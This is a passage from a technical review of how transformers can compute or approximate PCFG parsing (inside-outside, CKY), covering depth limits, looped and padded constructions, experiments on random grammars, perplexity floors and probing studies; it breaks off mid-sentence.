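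If every sentence has the same known tree shape, inside-outside reduces to a simpler message-passing algorithm. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) proposes an implementation of this algorithm with one transformer layer per level of the tree. An easier task is deciding whether a grammar can generate a sentence at all. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sentence length is enough for this task, if the network also has a very large amount of blank input to use as working space.

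## How depth and ambiguity limit parsing by transformers

A trained transformer uses the same number of layers for every sentence, regardless of length, but the constructions of Zhao and colleagues need 2L−1 layers for sentences of up to L words. Jerad and colleagues show that depth probably has to grow with sentence length even for recognition, which means deciding whether a grammar generates a sentence. Their logarithmic-depth network needs less working space if the grammar is unambiguous.

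### Why a fixed number of layers isn't enough

Results of this kind treat a transformer as a circuit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) argues that circuits describe transformers better than the Chomsky hierarchy does, because a transformer computes in parallel and with fixed depth. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the grammars that generate them.

The relevant class of circuits is TC⁰, whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows at most polynomially. Their gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which make counting possible in a single step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that TC⁰ circuits can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass, assuming a fixed number of layers and about log N bits of precision for an input of N words. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates this result. TC⁰ is only an upper bound. *Putting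 Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that transformers with fixed precision can't recognise some of the languages in TC⁰.

Some context-free languages probably lie outside TC⁰. One example from Jerad and colleagues is the set of true Boolean formulas without variables, such as (1 ∨ 0) ∧ 1. A small context-free grammar generates this set, using one non-terminal for true formulas and another for false ones. Deciding whether a formula is true is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log N. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, but the standard conjecture is that they differ. If they do, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise this language at all lengths.

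The limit also applies to computing inside probabilities. A sentence belongs to the language exactly when its inside probability α(S,1,N) is greater than zero, so a network that computed inside probabilities for sentences of every length could also recognise the language. The same limit can apply to word prediction. If a grammar generates a formula followed by its truth value, predicting the last word requires evaluating the formula.

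The limit matters little for sentences of ordinary length, though. Only finitely many sentences have 50 words or fewer, so some fixed network can handle them all, even if it has to memorise them. Very long sentences are rare under a tight grammar, and a fixed-depth model could get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

Fixed-depth transformers can recognise correctly nested brackets of any number of types, which requires a context-free grammar. But under the same conjecture, they can't recognise every regular language, even though regular languages are a simpler class in the Chomsky hierarchy.

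### Phrases with a hole

Jerad and colleagues remove the limit by adding loops and padding. A looped transformer applies a fixed block of layers repeatedly (*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, 2026), and in their construction the number of repeats grows with the length of the sentence. A padded transformer reads the sentence followed by blank symbols. Each blank has its own hidden state, so padding adds memory without making the network wider.

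The extra memory matters because a sentence of N words has only N hidden states but about N²/2 spans. Zhao and colleagues widen the hidden states as the maximum sentence length L grows, so that the table of spans fits in them. Jerad and colleagues keep the width constant and assign each entry of their table to a blank padding token.

Each basic entry, called an item, records whether non-terminal A can generate the words from i to j, which is possible exactly when α(A,i,j) is greater than zero. CKY fills in the items from short spans to long ones. This can take N−1 rounds because each phrase can be processed only after its parts. If a tree branches to the right at every step, the chain of dependent phrases is almost as long as the sentence.

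To break up such chains, the algorithm also uses slashed items, which are phrases with a hole. A slashed item records whether X can generate the words from i to j when a phrase of type Y stands in for the words from p to q. If X is the start symbol and covers the whole sentence, this is possible exactly when the outside probability β(Y,p,q) is greater than zero. In "x x y", S can cover the sentence with a hole for D over the last two words (β = 0.54) but not over the first two (β = 0). Slashed items are more general than outside probabilities because the outer phrase can be any phrase in the tree.

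### Cutting the tree in half

With slashed items, the algorithm can cut a tree at any node and separately check the phrase below the cut and the rest of the tree, which has a hole where that phrase was. Camille Jordan proved in 1869 that every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size, rounded up. Repeated cuts at such nodes reduce any parse tree to single words in a logarithmic number of steps.

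For a 1,024-word sentence whose tree always branches to the right, working from short spans to long ones takes 1,023 rounds. The balanced method first cuts the tree at the phrase covering words 513 to 1,024, which leaves two pieces of about equal size, and then cuts each piece the same way. Jerad and colleagues prove a bound of 2⌈log₂(2N)⌉ rounds plus a constant for a sentence of N words, which is 22 plus a constant here.

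The positions of the balanced cuts aren't given in advance, so the network tries every cut at once. There are about N⁴ slashed items, since each has four endpoints, and about N² places to cut each one. The network uses one blank padding token for every combination of item and cut, so the padding grows as N⁶.

Each blank stores "true", "false" or "unknown". In every repeat of the looped block, the blank for a cut reads the values of its two pieces and becomes true if both are true. The blank for an item then reads the values of all its possible cuts and becomes true if any of them is true. After a number of repeats proportional to log N, the network accepts the sentence if the item for S over all the words is true.

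For a 25-word sentence, N⁶ is about 244 million, even without constant factors. An attention head that compared all pairs of that many positions would make about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. Ordinary CKY visits only 2,600 combinations of start, end and split point for the same sentence, so reducing the depth this way greatly increases the total work.

### Savings for unambiguous grammars

If a language has a grammar that gives each sentence only one tree, a different algorithm published by Chytil and colleagues in 1991 needs much less space. It starts by marking the items for single words. In each round, it draws an arrow from a possible parent to one of its children if the other child is already marked. It then marks each parent that has a path of arrows to a marked item.

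In an unambiguous grammar, at most one path connects any two items, so the arrows leading out from each item form a tree. A looped transformer can follow all these trees at once in about log N repeats. The algorithm needs about log N rounds, which gives log² N repeats in total. Each of the N² items has at most about N arrows, so the padding grows only as N³.

Linear grammars, whose rules have at most one non-terminal on the right-hand side, need even less. The sibling of a phrase is always a single word, which is marked from the start, so one round is enough and each item has only a constant number of arrows.

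| Languages | Repeats of the looped block | Padding symbols | Padding if all heads look only to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free | log N | N⁶ | N⁷ |
| Unambiguous | log² N | N³ | N⁴ |
| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² | N³ |

These growth rates omit constant factors. The third column assumes that some heads can attend in both directions. All the constructions replace softmax with an idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

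The table lists resources that are sufficient for recognition, so it doesn't prove that ambiguity makes recognition harder. A better algorithm might recognise ambiguous languages with less padding, and the general method already uses fewer repeats than the one for unambiguous languages.

### Loops and depth in trained networks

Jerad and colleagues also trained small networks, limited to 1.2 million parameters, to recognise six languages. The fixed-depth version had six layers, and the looped versions repeated the middle two layers log N times. The networks were trained on a million strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. The table gives the best accuracy from five runs, in percent.

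| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped, with padding proportional to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Nested brackets, one type | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Nested brackets, two types | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True formulas, operator between arguments | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True formulas, operator after arguments | 67 | 75 | 75 |

On the harder languages, the largest gains over fixed depth were 4 to 8 points. The 8-point gain was on formulas with the operator after its arguments, for which Jerad and colleagues had proved that looping is enough without padding. The gain was only 1 point when the operator was between its arguments.

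The experiments are a weak test of the theorems. The padding grew only in proportion to N, while the general constructions require N² or more, and all six languages are unambiguous. The score on formulas was 75%, far below the perfect score that suitable weights would achieve, so training didn't find those weights. Jerad and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer may be able to express a function but not learn it easily.

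Parley found another sign that depth matters by training networks to predict the last word of sentences from a three-level grammar. When all the training sentences had the same tree shape, three layers were enough to reach the lowest possible loss. When the shapes varied, three-layer networks never reached it, even with wider hidden states, about ten million training steps and a search over optimiser settings. Parley conjectures that four layers is the minimum. Six-layer networks trained better and more stably, and twelve layers gave no further improvement.

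Six layers were far fewer than the 53 that Zhao and colleagues' construction uses for the 27-word test sentences. For this grammar, the useful depth seems closer to tree height than to sentence length. But Parley tested only one grammar, and failed training runs don't prove that three layers can't do the task.

### From yes-or-no answers to probabilities

Jerad and colleagues prove theorems about recognition, a yes-or-no task. They note that inside-outside can also be written as a computation of weights for items and slashed items, but they don't prove that their transformer can compute those weights. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have extended these theorems to probabilities.

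The obvious way to get from recognition to probabilities is to change the arithmetic. Recognition combines truth values with "or" and "and", while probabilities require addition and multiplication. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) treats the two as different semirings, which are number systems with their own versions of addition and multiplication. For the ordinary inside recursion, switching semirings is enough.

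The balanced algorithm, however, can find the same tree through many cuts. This doesn't change the result when the algorithm combines answers with "or", but a sum counts the tree several times. In "x x y", each tree has five nodes, counting each preterminal and its word as one. The algorithm can split the tree at the root or cut it at any of the other four nodes. Even if all the smaller values were correct, adding all five options would give the sentence a probability of 5 × 0.3582 = 1.791.

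A correct version could count each tree at only one cut, at the node that covers more than half of the words and whose children each cover at most half. Every tree has exactly one such node. In the example, it is either D over the last two words or E over the first two. Their marginals are 0.1998 and 0.1584, which add up to the correct 0.3582.

An extension therefore looks feasible, but it would need a similar rule for phrases with holes. It would also have to deal with limited precision, because about log N bits are enough to store positions and truth values, but the exact probability of an N-word sentence can take a number of bits proportional to N.

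### Training transformers to output parses

Jerad and colleagues see their result that unambiguous languages require less padding as consistent with earlier experiments in which transformers struggled with ambiguous grammars. Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023), in *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, trained transformers to output a sentence's parse directly. For each span, a small network took as input half of the final hidden state at the first word and half of the one at the last word, and either chose a label for the span or classified it as not a phrase. The network classified each span separately, so parsing time grew roughly with the square of the sentence's length, compared with the cube for CKY.

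They first tested this on treebanks, starting from pretrained BERT models. The baseline was a parser by Kitaev and colleagues, which also uses BERT but runs a form of CKY on its scores. The table gives F1 scores on the test sets.

| | English | Chinese | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser with CKY | 95.48 | 92.13 | 90.32 | 88.55 |
| Direct prediction | 95.64 | 90.54 | 90.13 | 89.05 |

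Direct prediction was about as accurate as CKY except on Chinese, and about twice as fast, at 949 English sentences per second compared with 485. But the accuracy scores don't show whether the transformer had learned anything like CKY. A treebank has no known grammar, so a network that runs a parsing algorithm and one that has learned to imitate the annotators can get the same score.

### Random grammars with increasing ambiguity

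To separate the effects of depth and ambiguity, Khalighinejad and colleagues generated random PCFGs with 20 non-terminals and 100, 400 or 800 binary rules. They trained transformers from scratch on about 200,000 sentences from each grammar, each paired with its most probable tree according to CKY. The sentences had up to 30 words and averaged 18. They kept adding data until performance stopped improving, so a shortage of examples was unlikely to explain the errors.

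They measured ambiguity as the entropy of the tree given the sentence. If they used natural logarithms, the three entropies correspond to about 1.4, 54 and 17,000 equally likely trees.

| | 100 rules | 400 rules | 800 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the tree | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| F1, standard transformer | 98.31 | 87.86 | 74.80 |
| F1, shared layers | 98.61 | 89.89 | 79.91 |
| F1, shared layers and gradient decoding | 99.06 | 91.07 | 81.78 |

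The standard transformer scored more than 23 points lower on the most ambiguous grammar than on the least ambiguous one. Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude that it wasn't carrying out a CKY-like computation. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of about a point may be noise, but the overall decline is too large to be noise.

The results rule out exact CKY in these networks. They are weaker evidence against approximate CKY, because ambiguity would make that less accurate too. When the best trees are almost equally probable, a small error in their scores can change which one ranks first. Even the two bracketings of "x x y" are fairly close in probability, and a highly ambiguous grammar produces many trees that are closer still.

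Near-ties between parses can't be the whole explanation, though. On the 800-rule grammar, the log probability of the predicted trees averaged 0.45 per rule below that of CKY's trees. An 18-word tree uses 35 rules, including those that produce words, so the total gap would be about 16, making the predicted tree several million times less probable. Much of this could come from a few bad errors. The predicted trees sometimes contained rules that the grammar doesn't have, and the evaluation gave such rules a probability of about 10⁻⁵. Two or three of them would account for most of the gap.

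Part of the problem was training. The version with shared layers uses the same weights in every layer, which amounts to looping a fixed number of times. It scored 5 points higher than the standard transformer on the hardest grammar, with 11.1 million parameters instead of 89.6 million. The standard transformer could in principle have learned the same weights in every layer, so its training failed to find a better solution.

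CKY's best tree is a derivative of its score with respect to the scores of the spans, just as an outside probability is a derivative of the sentence's probability. Khalighinejad and colleagues therefore tried gradient decoding. They had the transformer compute a single score for the sentence and predicted the spans from that score's gradient with respect to the hidden states. This gave the best results on all three grammars but lost much of the speed advantage over CKY. On the 400-rule grammar, in batches of 128 sentences, gradient decoding parsed 1,632 sentences per second and CKY parsed 1,576.

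Khalighinejad and colleagues caution that their evidence covers only their own setup, and that other architectures or losses might do much better. A later study, *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (2026), also favours building the algorithm into the network. It presents a network designed around the steps of CKY and compares it with language models at carrying out the algorithm. With a suitable starting grammar, the network outperformed all of them, including fine-tuned Qwen models and a prompted Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. These language models are fairly small, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

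### What this means for models that predict words

Word prediction depends on sums over all trees, and a network could approximate those sums well but still be poor at picking the single best tree. In Zhao and colleagues' reduced versions of inside-outside, for example, parsing suffered far more than word prediction. The poor parses on random grammars are therefore compatible with nearly optimal word prediction.

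*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) finds a weakness in word prediction itself, but it uses "ambiguity" to mean the number of plausible next words. On synthetic text with known probabilities, small transformers predicted worse when more continuations were possible, and they gave some probability to impossible ones. Larger models and longer training reduced these errors. The number of plausible next words can be high or low however many parses a sentence has, so this finding doesn't explain the decline on random grammars.

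Khalighinejad and colleagues also tested whether learning to predict words helps with parsing. They trained a model to predict masked words in 500,000 sentences from the 800-rule grammar, without trees, and then fine-tuned it to output parses. This pretraining raised the standard transformer's F1 from 74.80 to 78.14. BERT models pretrained on natural language showed no such gain on the random grammars.

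The gain from pretraining didn't extend to the better architectures. With shared layers, F1 was 78.88 after pretraining and 79.91 without it. Adding gradient decoding raised these scores to 80.64 and 81.78. Pretraining may therefore have helped in much the same way as sharing layers, or simply given a hard-to-train network a better starting point.

It is also unclear how well the pretrained model had learned to predict words. Its perplexity on held-out sentences was 92.20, but Khalighinejad and colleagues don't report the lowest perplexity the grammar allows. Without that figure, the parsing scores could come from a model that predicts almost perfectly but still parses badly, or from one that had not yet learned the grammar.

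## How close trained models come to a grammar's exact predictions

Jumelet and Zuidema calculated the lowest possible perplexity on text from a very large grammar derived from English. They then trained masked and autoregressive models on text from the grammar and compared the models' predictions with the grammar's exact ones.

### A grammar derived from English

A PCFG with ordinary linguistic categories generates poor English. The probability of its rule for joining a noun phrase to a verb phrase doesn't depend on the particular words, so the verb is no more likely to be "bark" when the subject is "dogs" than when it is "cats". State splitting, a method Petrov and colleagues published in 2006, reduces this problem by dividing each symbol into more specialised ones. After each round, it undoes the splits that do little to raise the probability of the training text.

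Jumelet and Zuidema ran five rounds on 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from a corpus of books, which increased the number of non-terminals from 96 to 718. The final grammar has 54,497 words and about 2.5 million rules. Of these rules, 2.22 million produce words, 272,000 replace one symbol with two, and 13,000 replace one symbol with another.

The training set contains 7.5 million sentences sampled from the grammar, each 6 to 25 words long, for a total of 97 million words. The word frequencies closely resemble those of English, but the sentences often make no sense, as in "Josh kept departing thirty hundred alibis no king." The grammar also lost some of the cues that make English predictable. A masked model trained on the original book sentences reached a perplexity of 41.1, compared with 71.1 for the same architecture trained on the artificial text.

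The models were small versions of three masked architectures (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and two autoregressive ones (GPT-2 and OPT). Each had 8 layers, 8 heads per layer, 256-dimensional hidden states and between 9.5 and 15.6 million parameters. All were trained for one pass over the corpus.

### Computing the floor

For the masked models, Jumelet and Zuidema hid each word in turn and used inside and outside probabilities to compute its true probability given the rest of the sentence. For a sentence of n words, this gives the pseudo-perplexity

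$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \Pr(w_i\mid\text{rest})\Big)$$

(The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) It is called a "pseudo" perplexity because the masked-word probabilities don't multiply to the sentence's probability.

Running inside-outside with 2.5 million rules would be very slow, so Jumelet and Zuidema used coarse-to-fine parsing. This method first parses with the unsplit symbols and then considers the specialised versions of only the plausible ones. It may drop some extremely improbable rules in long sentences. They expect this to have no noticeable effect but didn't check.

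The autoregressive floor comes from ratios of prefix probabilities, computed with Stolcke's algorithm. The program used for this had no coarse-to-fine option and was so slow that the floor is based on only 1,100 word probabilities. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes the study, repeats the figures from the same sample.

A larger sample should now be feasible. *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a grammar into a slightly larger one that generates exactly the prefixes of the original sentences. Any fast parser can then compute prefix probabilities, and taking derivatives gives the weights of all possible next words.

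The length limits create another problem for the autoregressive floor. A masked model's input shows the sentence length, so excluding very short and very long sentences doesn't change the correct answer. But an autoregressive model can learn that every sentence has 6 to 25 words, which the grammar's prefix probabilities don't take into account. A perfect model could therefore score slightly below the supposed floor.

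### The remaining gap

The table shows each model's extra loss, which is its average negative log probability per word minus that of the exact predictions. On average, the extra loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the grammar's distribution and the model's, which is zero only if the two are identical.

| | Perplexity | Above the floor | Extra loss per word | R² | Rank correlation |
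|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Masked: exact grammar** | 63.9 | | | | |
| BERT | 71.9 | 12.5% | 0.118 | 0.927 | 0.969 |
| RoBERTa | 71.8 | 12.4% | 0.117 | 0.927 | 0.969 |
| DeBERTa | 71.1 | 11.3% | 0.107 | 0.930 | 0.970 |
| **Autoregressive: exact grammar** | 183.1 | | | | |
| GPT-2 | 192.8 | 5.3% | 0.052 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| OPT | 194.2 | 6.1% | 0.059 | 0.967 | 0.983 |

The autoregressive models came closer to their floor, although their task is harder. This may be partly because they received more feedback, since masked training usually scores only about 15% of the words in each pass.

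The correlations compare the log probabilities that the model and the grammar gave to the words that actually occurred. They are high, but even a model that used only word frequencies would show some correlation, because almost any model gives common words high probabilities. Jumelet and Zuidema don't report such a baseline.

A model with a masked gap of 11% to 12% could also still make serious errors about the parse tree. When Zhao and colleagues combined 20 symbols into 10 heads, on a different grammar, perplexity rose by about this much and parsing accuracy fell by a large amount.

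Jumelet and Zuidema trained DeBERTa models with 1 to 20 layers and found that perplexity kept falling with size, though a considerable gap to the grammar's exact predictions remained. When they varied the amount of training data, the masked models stopped improving at about 500,000 sentences, while the autoregressive ones continued to improve. But each of these runs lasted 15,000 steps, which at the study's usual batch size of 64 covers only 960,000 sentences. If the batch size was the same here, the experiment provides little evidence about larger corpora.

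### Word classes during training

To see what the DeBERTa model learned first, Jumelet and Zuidema grouped the words into seven broad classes and compared the model's log probabilities with the grammar's throughout training. Punctuation and pronouns were close to correct from the start, while other classes took longer. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that punctuation depends mostly on position, since most sentences end with a full stop. A model can therefore get partway to the grammar's exact predictions after learning very little of its structure.

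They also trained a probe to read the preterminal above each word, which corresponds to the word's part of speech. The test words differed from the training words, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising each word's usual tag. Its accuracy levelled off at about 90% after 40% of training. The preterminal information was present from around layer 3 and remained in the upper layers.

The probe did worse on words where the model's predictions were further from the grammar's (a rank correlation of −0.51). Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that a model must represent parts of speech to predict well. That may be true, but the correlation could also arise because unusual sentences make both the tag and the word harder to predict. In addition, the probe's target was the tag in the tree that generated the sentence, not a probability summed over all possible trees, so the 90% result doesn't show whether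 the model computes probabilities for longer spans.

### What a small gap proves

A network that runs inside-outside exactly and uses the result must reach the floor. But reaching the floor doesn't prove that a network runs inside-outside, because the twelve-entry lookup table for the three-word grammar also reaches it without any span marginals. Each entry in the table is the correct probability that the hidden word is x given the visible words, which are listed from left to right.

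| Visible words | First word hidden | Middle word hidden | Last word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, x | 0.760 | 0.401 | 0.276 |
| x, y | 0.702 | 0.855 | 0.771 |
| y, x | 0.888 | 0.626 | 0.222 |
| y, y | 0.760 | 0.888 | 0.573 |

The training text doesn't determine the marginals. A different grammar could generate the same eight sentences with the same probabilities but always group the last two words together. It would need only a separate symbol for each possible beginning, to keep track of the words so far. Under that grammar, the grouping x (x y) has probability 1 instead of 0.558. Because the two grammars produce identical training data, a model can't learn from the data which grouping is right. If a trained network does contain the original grammar's marginals, there must be a reason besides the fit to the data, perhaps that the original grammar describes the text more compactly.

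A predictor can be even simpler and still come close to the floor. One that predicts the third word from the second and ignores the first has an average loss of 0.573, compared with the optimal 0.568, so its perplexity is only 0.5% above the floor. GPT-2's gap on the large grammar was about ten times as big. The two grammars are too different to compare directly, but a gap of a few percent clearly doesn't mean much unless we know how well simple predictors do.

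*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem for hidden Markov models, which generate text from a sequence of hidden states rather than a tree. It compares language models with predictors that use only the last k words. Jumelet and Zuidema have no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of their models' success could come from local word patterns.

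According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Shai and colleagues showed that a transformer that minimises next-word loss must represent the distribution over all future text, not only over the next word. This is still a weaker requirement than computing span probabilities. For example, after "x x" only one word remains, and it is y with probability 0.724. A network can store this number without storing the 0.6 probability of the grouping x (x …).

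### Why shortcuts become expensive

Lookup tables stop being practical as sentences get longer. With two words in the vocabulary, a table for 25-word sentences would need about 419 million entries. Jumelet and Zuidema's sentences average about 13 words, and at a perplexity of 183 per word there are effectively about 10²⁹ sentences of that length. The training set has 7.5 million, so a model will almost never have seen the exact context of a test word and has to generalise from shorter pieces.

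In Parley's experiments, the models had to predict the last word of 27-word sentences in which every symbol split into three. The grammar can generate about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ such sentences. By the last checkpoint that Parley examined, each model had trained on about 268 million sentences, only about 33,000 of which would have had this tree shape. The six-layer networks still reached the floor on new sentences, so they can't have memorised whole contexts.

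Parley also computed the losses of simpler strategies, such as using only the two preceding words or only the lower levels of the grammar. During training, the model's loss levelled off at these values before reaching the floor. Because the final loss is lower than these values, it rules out those particular strategies.

A close match to the grammar's exact predictions doesn't rule out other strategies that predict equally well. With Parley's settings, a model that knows the rules can almost always work out a unique tree shape for the sentence. A network that found this shape and ignored all others would predict about as well as one that summed over every possible tree. With an ambiguous grammar, this shortcut would be much less accurate, because the alternative trees would also contribute to the correct prediction.

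### Models at or near the floor

Other studies, using simpler grammars, have brought transformers much closer to exact prediction than Jumelet and Zuidema did. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) trained a five-layer autoregressive model on 32-word sentences that all had the same tree shape. The model's total loss per sentence was within 0.033 of the optimum. That is about 0.001 per word, about one-fiftieth of GPT-2's gap on the large grammar.

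A model with a low average loss can still make large errors in rare contexts. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained a small transformer on nested brackets until its average loss was very low, then tested it on valid but improbable beginnings of strings. The error stayed low when they lengthened the beginning with more completed brackets, but it grew when they opened more and more brackets inside one another. The correct next-symbol distribution was the same in every test, so a model that computed prefix probabilities exactly would have done equally well on all of them. Deep nesting is so rare in the training distribution that these failures barely affected the average loss.

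Even if a model's predictions matched the grammar's exactly in every context, that would not show which algorithm the model uses. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare two exact methods of predicting the next word when the tree's shape is known. Both start by passing information up the tree, from the words to the larger phrases. The first method, belief propagation, then passes information back down one level at a time until it reaches the next word. The second replaces this downward pass with a single calculation. For a tree with four levels, belief propagation takes seven steps and the shortcut takes five, but they give identical predictions.

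Doshi and colleagues found signs of both the full method and the shortcut in trained transformers. They used two artificial languages that shared the upper rules of the grammar but had different lower rules and words, and measured how similarly each layer represented a sentence and its translation. The similarity should peak in the middle layers if a model uses the full method, and just before the last layer if it uses the shortcut. The models matched the shortcut when the training data had no mixed-language sentences, but matched the full method when the researchers switched the language of about 10% of the phrases. The amount of training data also affected the results.

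The shortcut never computes the intermediate downward messages, which are the fixed-tree counterparts of outside probabilities for phrases. A network using the shortcut could therefore predict perfectly without containing these quantities. Doshi and colleagues argue that the shortcut depends on knowing the tree shape in advance. Their models trained on varying trees showed the pattern of the full method.

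## Probing masked models for span marginals

Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so evidence that a network computes inside-outside quantities has to come from its hidden states. Zhao and colleagues trained masked models on sentences from their English-based PCFG, then probed those states for each sentence's parse tree and the marginal probabilities of its spans.

### The problem with English text

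Probes had already recovered parse trees from models trained on English. *Parsing as Pretraining* (Vilares, Strzyz et al., 2020) reached an F1 of 78.2 with BERT, and *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih et al., 2022) reached 82.6 with RoBERTa. But the meanings of English words also give clues about structure. In "she ate the soup with a spoon", anyone who knows that people eat with spoons can guess that "with a spoon" belongs with "ate". A probe might rely on similar associations between words.

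Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with meaningless sentences. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in sentences from an English treebank with invented words that had suitable endings, which left the trees unchanged. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using hidden states from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on both versions. The probes predicted dependency trees, which link words directly to one another instead of grouping them into phrases.

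Every model did worse on the meaningless sentences. With one probe, the share of correct links fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. For the other probe, the researchers compared each model with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%, while GPT-2 fell behind it.

Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that such probes don't isolate syntax, and they suggest artificial treebanks for future work. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained only on ordinary sentences, so the probes themselves could be at fault, and with the first probe BERT still scored 20.4 points above a context-free baseline.

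Arps and colleagues used a gentler manipulation, replacing a third or two thirds of the words in the PTB with other real words that occur in the same grammatical context. Probes for phrase structure still performed well, so meaning is unlikely to explain all of their success. However, *Derivational Probing* (2025) still lists semantic cues as a factor that its experiments don't fully control. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most probe scores are averages over natural text, which makes it hard to tell abstract syntax from statistical shortcuts.

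Zhao and colleagues removed the problem by training the model on sentences sampled from a PCFG, in which words are related only through the tree. The grammar also provides exact marginals for every span, whereas a treebank provides only one tree per sentence.

### Six models and their perplexities

The training set had 10 million sentences with an average length of 25 words. Zhao and colleagues trained six models. One was RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, and the other five changed either the number of layers (to 1, 3 or 6) or the number of heads per layer (to 3 or 24). They probed each model after 5,000 training steps, when the loss seemed to have converged.

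Four of the six models had nearly the same perplexity on held-out sentences, between 104.5 and 106.7. The one-layer model reached 110.6 and the three-head model 117.4. The one-layer model's loss per masked word was only 0.056 higher than the best model's.

Zhao and colleagues don't report the lowest possible perplexity for this task, which they could have computed by running inside-outside on the version of the grammar that treats the mask as a word. The exact algorithm's perplexity of 50.8 isn't comparable, because it was measured with only one mask per sentence, while the models had to fill in many. We therefore don't know how close the probed models are to optimal.

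### Recovering a tree from one number per word

A probe that outputs a whole tree would need its own parsing algorithm, and we might then learn little about the model from its success. Vilares and colleagues avoided this by having the probe predict a separate label for each word. The labels come from *Constituent Parsing as Sequence Labeling* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2018).

For each pair of neighbouring words, the method finds the lowest node in the tree that covers both and measures its depth below the root. The label at word i is the change in this depth from one pair to the next:

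$$\text{tar}(i)=\text{depth}(i,i+1)-\text{depth}(i-1,i)$$

In "x x y", the label of the middle word determines the bracketing. If the tree is x (x y), the first pair meets at the root (depth 0) and the second pair at D (depth 1), so the label is +1. If the tree is (x x) y, the depths are 1 and 0, and the label is −1.

For longer sentences, adding up the labels gives the depth for every pair, up to a constant. The root separates the pair with the smallest depth, so the sentence splits there. Applying the same rule to each part produces the rest of the tree. With four words, for example, the labels −1 and +1 give depths in the pattern 1, 0, 1, so the sentence splits in the middle into two phrases of two words. Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares proved that their encoding never gives two different trees the same labels, as long as no node has only one child.

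The probe used by Zhao and colleagues takes two hidden states as input, one from the word being probed and one from the end-of-sentence marker. Below, "two-layer" refers to the version with a hidden layer. They trained and tested both versions on synthetic sentences, then on the PTB, and also trained them on synthetic sentences and tested them on the PTB. In all three cases, the language model was trained only on synthetic text. The table gives sentence F1 for the model with 12 layers and 12 heads, using whichever layer worked best.

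| | Synthetic text | PTB | Synthetic to PTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inside-outside | 81.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Best layer, two-layer probe | 73.7 | 71.3 | 67.0 |
| Best layer, linear probe | 71.3 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| Layer 0, three adjacent words, two-layer probe | 62.7 | 63.9 | 57.0 |
| Layer 0, one word, two-layer probe | 39.1 | 39.3 | 33.3 |

(The paper prints 81.6 for the exact algorithm in the last column too, but the test sentences there come from the PTB, where the algorithm scores 78.8.)

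Even the exact algorithm scores only 81.6 on text from its own grammar, because many sentences are ambiguous and the tree that generated a sentence isn't always the most probable one given its words. The two-layer probe reaches about nine-tenths of that ceiling. Its PTB score of 71.3 also matches that of the 15-head approximation of inside-outside, though the two methods could still make quite different mistakes.

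### How much of the tree is local

Scores from layer 0 were below 41 for every model in every setting, so the probe's sensitivity looks very large, at about 35 points.

Most of this gain doesn't require deep processing, though. Zhao and colleagues also gave a two-layer probe the layer-0 states of each word and its two neighbours, and it reached an F1 of 62.7 on synthetic text. Adding the neighbours therefore accounts for about 24 of the 35 points, and a transformer can collect information about neighbouring words in its first layer.

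The remaining 11 points are harder to explain this way. They make up more than half of the gap between the three-word baseline and the exact algorithm, and the comparison slightly understates the model's advantage, since its probes also score higher when they receive three adjacent states. So the hidden states do contain information about the tree that isn't available from the nearest words, though much less than the layer-0 comparison suggests.

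F1 favours local information because it counts all spans equally and most spans are short. In a perfectly balanced tree, half the phrases have two words. Vilares and colleagues found that probes of BERT did worse on long phrases than on short ones, with an F1 above 80 for two-word spans and below 60 for ten-word spans.

The information also appears early. With the linear probe, F1 was at least 60 from layer 1 in every model except the one with three heads. It then rose until layer 3 or 4 and stayed nearly flat after that. The exact constructions would have completed only spans of four or five words by then.

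### Probing for the marginals

A parse tree is a by-product of inside-outside that other methods can also find, so Zhao and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict the marginals themselves, with a separate probe for each span length.

The input is the final-layer hidden states of the first and last words of the span. To obtain the target, they take the largest marginal that any symbol has over the span, and divide it by the largest marginal of any span in the same sentence:

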